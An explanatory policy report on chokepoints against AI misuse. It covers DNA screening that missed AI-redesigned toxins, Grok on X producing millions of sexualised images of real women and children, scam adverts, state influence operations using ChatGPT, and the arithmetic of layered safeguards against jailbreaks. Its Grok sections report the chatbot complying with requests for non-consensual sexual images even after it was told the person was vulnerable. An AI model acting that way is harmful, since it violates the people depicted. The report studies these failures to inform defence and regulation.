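In 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, began studying whether DNA screening software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. With colleagues from screening companies and elsewhere, they produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the software. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

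The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the new designs. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of them. The team then spent ten months working confidentially with the developers of the screening software. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team distributed the resulting update to DNA companies around the world before publishing anything.

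After the update, the tools caught an average of 72 per cent of all the designs and 97 per cent of those that computer predictions rated most likely to work (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*). The higher figure matters more for safety, because a design that doesn't work as a toxin does little harm if it gets through, but that figure depends on the predictions. When researchers later made a few similarly redesigned harmless proteins, these did not reliably keep their original function, so the designs that the tools still miss may be less dangerous than predicted.

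The repair is encouraging because it improved a shared defence before the problem became public, without retraining any AI model. But it took most of a year, and the protein design tools kept improving in that time. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* (2026) describes whether screening can keep up as an open question.

The journal *Science* rejected the first version of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the results, but a full description might have helped an attacker. As The Tech (2025) reports, Horvitz endowed a non-profit group to decide how much of the sensitive material to share with each person. *Science* accepted this arrangement, its first use of tiered access, and published the paper. The arrangement resembles the trusted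 access that AI companies offer.

### How many suppliers have to screen

Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030:

- More than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or machines for making it screen both orders and customers.
- Attackers can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.
- In realistic tests, 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.

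It chose 80 per cent with the help of a mathematical model developed with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, order from a supplier that doesn't screen, or order from one that does and may or may not be caught. An attacker whose order fails may try again unless the police intervene. In the model, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves very little, but the benefits rise quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent.

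A simplified version shows why. Suppose that attackers choose suppliers at random, and call the chance that any one order gets through *p*:

*p* = 1 − (share of suppliers that screen × share of dangerous orders that screening catches)

If *r* is the chance that a blocked attacker tries again, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is:

*p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*)

The table assumes that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. The values of *r* are invented.

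| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's eventual success if 9 in 10 blocked attackers try again | Attacker's eventual success if 5 in 10 try again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% |

The response to a blocked order matters about as much as the number of suppliers that screen. At 80 per cent coverage, an attacker who nearly always tries again after a refusal still usually succeeds, so refusing an order and reporting the customer achieves much more than refusing it alone. Each extra supplier that screens also adds more benefit than the last, up to full coverage, so the table gives no reason to stop at 80 per cent. Sentinel Bio agrees that this figure is a target rather than a threshold.

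Sentinel Bio cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, as evidence that partial coverage can work. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison supports keeping attackers uncertain and investigating those who are caught. It is weaker evidence that partial coverage is enough, because a professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to buy DNA only a few times. In Sentinel Bio's own model, very low coverage also has almost no benefit.

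Nobody knows how far the industry is from the target. Big Think reports that by December 2025 the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit group that develops screening tools, had identified 69 DNA companies that screened and 16 that did not. It had no information about more than 600 others. About a tenth of the companies were known to screen, but the true share could be much higher.

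### The American policy of November 2026

In 2006 a US advisory board urged the government to make federally funded researchers buy DNA only from companies that screen orders (Asimov Press). The government adopted such a rule in 2024 but let suppliers attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

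The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life science research, directly or through another organisation, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from certified suppliers.

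To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also test suppliers and their software, which addresses the weakness of self-certification. New benchtop machines must block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

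Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases but also much more work for their biosafety officers, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that Esvelt still welcomes the policy and that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. It also reports several objections. The rules bind only people who take federal money, and the next president can change the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the requirements for benchtop machines apply to new ones, while manufacturers are merely encouraged to replace or buy back those already in laboratories. Endy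 doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. This is a serious concern because the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If nobody can afford to test the standard, screening would in practice return to self-certification.

Supporters reply that federal money influences more than federal laboratories. A supplier that has to screen orders from its university customers may find it simpler to screen all orders. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. They also say that few machines are in use so far, and that building in controls now will be far easier than adding them to thousands later.

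### A law for every supplier

Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would cover everyone, including foreign companies, who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making them, to people in the United States.

The bill gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to write the rules and requires a review at least every two years after that. Suppliers would have to check sequences and customers, and would face audits and unannounced tests. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. The bill also includes a confidential way for suppliers to compare suspicious orders. Customer information shared this way would be exempt from public records requests, which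 matters to companies whose orders reveal what medicine they are developing.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan bill, described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, would have NIST develop technical standards.

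DNA synthesis companies largely support mandatory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies signed the June letter to Congress alongside the heads of AI laboratories. They have a commercial reason as well as a public one, since companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks.

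### Britain, the European Union, New Zealand and China

Other governments are also moving toward mandatory screening. Britain's 2025 biological security strategy made it a priority. The European Union included it in its proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. None of these plans had produced a working mandate by June 2026, according to Sentinel Bio's guide.

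Screening coverage depends heavily on China. According to the guide, 33 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. If every American and European supplier screened, only 36 per cent of companies would be covered, well below the level at which Sentinel Bio's model begins to show large benefits. Adding China would raise coverage to 69 per cent, so reaching the 80 per cent target would also require suppliers elsewhere.

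These are shares of companies rather than of DNA sold, and some suppliers screen without being legally required to. Leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps, and the international consortium has Chinese members. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies that sell mainly at home.

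### Who pays and who waits

A supplier that screens DNA orders must either charge customers more or earn less. If its competitors don't screen, raising prices may lose it business. Requiring all suppliers to screen removes that disadvantage and passes most of the cost to customers, who are often spending public research money.

Checking DNA sequences costs little because free software can screen a typical gene in about a second. Checking customers is more expensive, since people do much of it by hand. A study cited in Sentinel Bio's guide put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who places one order, the manual check would add 7 to 20 per cent and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. The cost per order would be lower for regular customers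 if the supplier didn't repeat the whole check every time.

Analysts at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would save society £3.50 by preventing pandemics. They put the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of roughly £60 million a year. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how many attackers screening would stop, and there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. If the true benefit were less than about two-sevenths of the estimate, the policy would cost more than it saved.

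Delay is harder to quantify because it depends on how quickly reviewers and customers answer each other's questions. Most customers order harmless sequences and should hardly notice the software. The delays affect new customers and scientists who work with dangerous pathogens, including those developing vaccines. A researcher who buys from three companies currently has to pass three separate checks. Sentinel Bio is funding work on a credential that a researcher could earn once and use with any supplier and with AI services.

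The Senate bill would reduce delays by letting suppliers offer established institutions a faster review and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Like trusted access to AI models, faster review would help university scientists more than new companies or independent researchers.

### Watermarks and changing lists

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of regulated sequences won't be enough once AI can readily design new organisms. Researchers are therefore developing software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of only comparing it with known ones. Such software could also reduce false alarms, since a regulated organism has many harmless genes.

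Google DeepMind has proposed giving suppliers more information about where a design came from. Its SynthID Bio adds a hidden pattern, or watermark, to a protein designed by AI without impairing the protein's function. A supplier with the right key could detect the watermark and check it against what the customer had said. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that if only design tools with good safeguards added such watermarks, a watermark would indicate that the order was probably safe.

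Watermarking is more useful for clearing honest customers than for catching attackers. Natural genes have no watermark, and neither do designs from tools that don't add one, so a supplier can't treat every unmarked order as suspicious. NTI acknowledges that a watermark doesn't by itself prevent misuse. But if reviewers could use watermarks to clear many unfamiliar designs quickly, they would have more time for the rest. The method is still a proof of concept, and suppliers can't rely on it until widely used design tools adopt it.

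Sentinel Bio no longer assumes that screening will remain the best place to intervene. A day after the American policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed it as a big step towards the 2030 targets. They also wrote that technical advances over the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. Campaigners rarely say this about their main cause, and it makes their continued support for screening more credible.

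### Harms that need no DNA order

Screening can't stop someone who already has a dangerous organism. Sentinel Bio considers access to live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as DNA orders, because altering an existing pathogen is far easier than building one from its sequence. Governments have regulated access to live pathogens separately for decades. In the 1990s, police in Ohio found vials of deadly bacteria in the car of a man who had ordered them legally, and the case led to new laws on selling bacteria and viruses. Gronvall says scientists also have many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on live pathogens and on companies that do laboratory work for others.

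Governments are even harder to stop by screening DNA orders, because a state can make its own DNA in its own laboratories. Endy warns that concentrating on flaws in screening software could distract people from secret state weapons programmes. Customer checks are also weaker against insiders. Records may help to identify an insider afterwards, but by then a contagious disease may already be spreading.

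Gronvall would therefore put more money into vaccines, hospital preparations and other defences against future pandemics. Unlike screening, these also protect people from natural outbreaks, but they are slow to build. Even in the fastest vaccine campaign in history, against COVID-19, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Sentinel Bio's guide presents screening mainly as a way to gain time for such defences. On that view, screening doesn't have to stop every attacker indefinitely, as long as vaccines and protective equipment are ready before attackers find another route.

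## Can platforms and payment firms stop abusive images and deception?

A DNA supplier can refuse an order before it does any damage. When a platform finds a sexual image of a child, or of an adult who did not consent to it, making the image has already caused harm, and the platform can only stop other people from seeing and sharing it. If a platform blocks a fake investment advert in time, it prevents all of the damage.

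Platforms and payment firms should therefore be more effective against deception than against abusive images. Their success against either also depends on how hard they look for it and where people go when a firm turns them away.

### Recognising an image a second time

The standard defence against known abuse images is hash matching. A program shrinks a picture, drops the colour and turns the pattern of light and dark into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash. It compares this hash with a list of hashes from images that trained analysts have judged illegal. Organisations can share this list without sharing the images. Resizing a picture changes its hash only slightly, so the program also accepts near matches.

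Choosing how close a match must be involves a trade-off. Suppose a hash has 64 binary digits and the program accepts up to 10 differences. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, two would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a platform that compared every upload with a list of a million hashes would wrongly flag about one upload in 100. Real systems need longer hashes or stricter limits, and people to review the matches.

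Hash matching works well for known images because once an analyst has reviewed a picture, any company with the list of hashes can block copies without another employee having to see it. Adults can use the same method to protect their own intimate pictures. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, computes a picture's hash on the owner's phone and sends participating platforms only the hash.

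Hash matching compares uploads with a list of known abusive images, so it can't catch a newly generated image the first time someone posts it. It can block reposts once an analyst has judged the image abusive, but generators can produce images much faster than analysts can review them. To catch new images, a platform needs a classifier or a human reviewer, and both make more mistakes than hash matching.

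The number of new images is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from American companies, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a poor measure of how much people are producing. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of those reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it collected to train AI.

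### Grok on X

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone making a fake nude used to need a suitable tool and a photograph, work in private, and then post the result somewhere else. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, combined these steps on the social network X, which xAI also owned. Users could publicly ask Grok to alter a picture, and its reply was also public.

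The arrangement gave one company control of every stage, from the training data to the removal of posts.

From 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in a set of 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images, including images of men and children.

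The campaign group's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated that there were more than 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 through chance alone. Neither estimate of the total took account of consent, and the campaign group counted people in swimwear, so some of the images may have been harmless. But even if nine-tenths of the 1.8 million were harmless, the remaining 180,000 would be about four times the 43,000 videos that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, hosted at its peak in 2023.

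X first restricted how people could use the model. On 8 January it limited image generation to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account on X to get pictures of real people in revealing clothes. According to Conger and colleagues, this rule did not at first cover the company's other Grok services.

Charging for access is a crude safeguard because it keeps out some honest users and doesn't stop abusers who are willing to pay. An audit cited by Fontana and colleagues concluded that the company was making money from the feature without addressing the risk.

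Removal from the platform was also incomplete. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January.

Reuters reporters then tested the new limits. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still made such images even when they said the person had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those 45 the reporters had said the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be due to chance. More importantly, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests, which shows that other developers already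 knew how to prevent this.

Some critics also blame the training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI reused Grok's abusive images to train it.

### What remained after the restrictions

The best evidence on Grok after January comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected 2 million public conversations with it between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image in about 50,000 of the conversations they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of the flagged conversations, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,000, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

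That is far below January's share, but the January estimates counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those a user had explicitly requested. They also could not analyse images that had since disappeared, some of which X may have removed. The restrictions probably reduced the abuse a great deal, but it continued throughout the five weeks. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's platform.

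A few people made many of the images. The 1,526 cases in the sample involved 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56 per cent of the total, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Closing those nine users' accounts would have prevented their cases, at least until they opened new accounts.

Finding the images reliably takes people as well as software. About 42 per cent of the conversations the AI model flagged were false alarms. Three of the researchers separately judged the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. The work is also unpleasant, so the team had only one person review all the flagged conversations to limit how many people saw them.

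At its peak in January, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day. If a detector flagged images at the same rate as in the study, reviewers would have about 26,000 to check each day. At 30 seconds each, this would take roughly 27 people working eight-hour days, and more in January, when a much larger share of the images was sexual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Even a hundred reviewers would be a small team for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

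### Eleven months of investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that Ofcom planned tests in February and March with its own accounts and devices.

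Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw their services. In October, after X had fixed a fault, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet reached a provisional finding.

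The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk because it considered its controls adequate. The investigation was still open in early December.

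American lawsuits differ on who is responsible. In July, xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, a man in South Carolina who allegedly generated child abuse images with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits blaming the company. In November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed two more. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their argument that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok. Both the user and the company could be at fault, but only the company can change what Grok produces for other users.

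X introduced its first restriction within nine days, while the British and European regulators have not reached a decision in almost eleven months. The threat of penalties may have hastened X's restrictions, so the comparison is a little unfair to the regulators. But when making the image is itself the harm, a ruling a year later can only help future victims.

### Which stage each law targets

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Hash matching is well suited to finding those copies. The law does little about the initial harm, because the removal duty begins only after a victim has found and reported the image.

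A 2024 study of X suggests that a legal duty can still make a large difference. Fontana and colleagues report that complaints about non-consensual sexual content led to no removals over three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints.

A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove lawful images. If a platform risks a penalty for leaving an image up but none for taking a lawful one down, the safe choice is to remove anything doubtful. Faster reviews are also not necessarily better. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X had become quicker at reviewing complaints about hate and terrorist content, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it removed illegal posts.

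The European Union's newest rule bans nudification services, which are apps and websites that alter an ordinary photo to make the person look naked. It applies before anyone posts an image. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that before the ban, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency.

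The EU ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, to sell a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Euronews (2026) reports that app stores must remove nudification services or face severe penalties.

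| Law | Who has to act | Stage it targets | What it mostly leaves to other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who post images, and platforms | Outside the model | Making the image |
| EU ban in the AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Model training and use | Images already in circulation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | Outside the model, and use where a platform has its own AI | Stand-alone nudification apps |
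| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, among others | Outside the model | Some stand-alone chatbots |

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition or only better enforcement of its existing rules. For Grok, better enforcement might have been enough. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the Digital Services Act could apply to Grok only because it was part of X. British law similarly treats AI images that users share on a platform like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that people use alone, according to Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms*. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

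None of these laws solves the problem of open models. The European ban forbids abusive use as well as sale, but if someone uses a downloaded model at home, the police may not find out unless the images appear somewhere.

### When payment firms and hosts withdraw

The spam studies showed that payment firms have shut down some online trades. Nudification services also look like a promising target because many of them charge users. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate that these apps form an economy of more than $36 million. Forty-seven state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies in 2025 to find sellers of deepfake tools and remove them from their networks. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of a community that makes abusive images, identifies payment processors and the hosts of models and files as chokepoints, but warns against overly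 broad rules.

Civitai, a large site where people share image models, lost its card processor in May 2025. Payment pressure changed the site's rules, and 404 Media reported that Civitai banned models and images depicting real people. But the site stayed open and turned to cryptocurrency. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that cutting off income has had limited deterrent effects. Sites that lose mainstream advertisers may turn to fringe advertising networks. Civitai's experience doesn't settle whether fewer people made abusive images afterwards, because a site can lose its processor without losing its users.

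The evidence about hosting is better. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, a site that hosted fake sexual images, closed for good, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened on three other such sites.

They needed an estimate of how many posts those sites would have had anyway. For each site, they combined several sections with other kinds of pornography, weighting them so that the mixture had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the closure. The effect is then the difference between the two afterwards:

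effect = actual posts − posts predicted from the other sections

They also repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the affected one, to check whether the change in the deepfake section was unusually large. The table shows the average weekly difference over the next 23 weeks.

| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
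| First site, fake and AI-generated images | 737 | 111 |
| Second site, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| Third site, requests for sexual images | 3,294 | Not measurable, because users are anonymous |

The change in each of the three sections was larger than in any comparison section. Two other sections on the second site, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the third site and found that 86 per cent were requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals.

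This is good evidence that activity on those sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that it moved there from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or about 134 a week on average. The first site alone gained more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end, its former users can't account for most of the increase. Posting on the first site had also begun to rise in March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro find net growth as well as displacement, and better and cheaper image generators could explain much of that growth.

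The study's data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, and the researchers found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites. They therefore measured how people reacted to a new law and a closure, not to enforcement. Repeating the study with data from after May 2026 could help measure reactions to enforcement.

The four conditions for a chokepoint help explain why closing a site achieved so little. MrDeepfakes was large, but people who wanted fake images could replace it in minutes for free. On the third site, strangers fulfil each other's requests, so there may be no payment for a bank to stop. Payment firms have more influence over apps that sell to the public. Forcing those apps out of business could still help, since many people who would use an easy app might never join a forum.

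### Whether deception depends on production or distribution

Displacement is less of a problem with deception than with abusive images. A propagandist who has to move to an obscure forum loses most of the audience, whereas a fake nude of a colleague harms her even if its maker can post it only there. If deceivers mainly lack an audience, platforms are in a stronger position against them, and giving everyone a model that can write propaganda should change little.

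Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 offer a partial test of whether platforms can stop deception. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed accounts belonging to both. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. They also set up a research centre in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

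The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention. Producing text took little effort in both parts of the campaign, but only the articles had editors willing to put them before existing readers. The Russian front also required people and preparation that a model can't supply.

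These cases support the view that distribution is the bottleneck, although convincing forgeries may have helped the Russian claims spread. But the evidence is limited, since it covers only two campaigns and comes from a company's own threat report. Banning the accounts also left the fake journalists' relationships with editors intact. Editors might have done more by asking for a video call, although AI is making that check less reliable.

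Limits on distribution can work without anyone judging the content. In April 2020 the messaging service WhatsApp lowered the number of chats to which users could forward a message at one time from five to one, if the message had already been forwarded many times. The company said that such forwards fell by 70 per cent. This figure covers messages of every kind, so it doesn't show how many false claims the limit stopped. The limit also inconveniences users passing on a genuine flood warning.

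Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated an earlier and looser limit using data from public groups. They found that it could delay a message's spread considerably but not stop a message that was popular enough. A delay is still useful in the days before an election because it gives corrections time to reach people.

Removing accounts is more selective. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that misinformation then fell, both from those accounts and among their followers. Some users who had spread misinformation but kept their accounts also left. The team could not determine how much of the fall the removals had caused, because so much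 else happened that week. In other research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review, some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, while others moved people to less visible places, where a propagandist reaches fewer strangers but may find more committed followers.

### Scam adverts

Platforms have their best opportunity to stop fraud when fraudsters advertise, because the fraudsters have to ask the platform for an audience and usually pay for it. The platform has the advert, the account that placed it and complaints from earlier victims, while a bank may have only the payment details.

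The European Commission thinks Meta has done too little to stop scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, describes millions of these adverts, which people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-generated or altered footage of public figures to suggest that those figures had profited from an investment. According to the Commission, Meta failed to adopt or adapt measures against fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The problem changed little over four annual risk reports.

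These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The findings suggest that distribution can be a good place to intervene even when the company in charge of it does the job badly.

Machine-readable labels may help a little. Jarovsky explains that, since 2 December, providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August have had to label their output as AI-generated. A platform could use the label to choose which adverts to review more closely. But many honest companies also make adverts with AI, and a fraudster's video may carry no label, so a platform can't tell from the label alone whether an advert is fraudulent.

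The Commission's main proposals concern the advertiser instead. It wants Meta to verify who is behind each advert, train its human reviewers better and share warnings with banks. Verification would work much like a DNA supplier's customer check, with similar drawbacks. A new shop might wait longer to place its first advert, and Meta would have to pay for staff and turn away some customers. But fraudsters could no longer replace a banned account in minutes, because they would need a new verified identity each time.

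## What layered safeguards gain and what they cost

Even if Meta verified every advertiser, some fraudulent adverts would still reach people. Every other safeguard has gaps too, which is the main reason to use several together, an approach called defence in depth. But each extra safeguard also blocks some honest people, so companies and governments have to decide how many to use.

### The case for several imperfect layers

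In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues compare defence in depth to protection against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they can greatly reduce infections. An AI company can similarly combine refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues also count controls outside the model as layers of defence, such as restrictions on the materials for a biological attack.

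The scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 also organised their research priorities around layered safeguards. They want research on assessing risks, building safer models, monitoring models in use and preparing society for harms that the other measures miss. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Grok is a clear example, since it fulfilled requests that other companies' systems refused. Some companies would gain more from adopting standard safeguards than from waiting for better ones.

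The comparison with disease is a little generous, because an attacker can deliberately search for something that gets past every layer at once.

### When one attack defeats every layer

Suppose a company uses three safeguards. Its classifier misses 10 per cent of attacks, its refusal training misses 20 per cent and its account monitoring misses 50 per cent. If the failures are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Then:

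share that gets past all three = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01

With all three layers in place, 1 per cent of attacks get through, compared with 10 per cent for the classifier alone. Layering also limits the damage if one layer fails. If a jailbreak makes the classifier useless, the other two layers still stop 90 per cent of attacks while the company repairs the classifier.

If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two layers, 10 per cent of attacks get through and the company has gained nothing by adding those layers.

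Even a small overlap in what the layers miss lets many more attacks through. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers and the layers fail independently on the rest, with each layer missing the same share of attacks overall as before. About 5.4 per cent of attacks would get through, over five times as many as in the first calculation.

Layers can also stop more attacks than they would if their failures were independent. If refusal training is good at stopping exactly the attacks that the classifier misses, less than 1 per cent might get through, or even none. A company choosing a second safeguard should therefore look for one with different weaknesses from the first, even if another scores better by itself.

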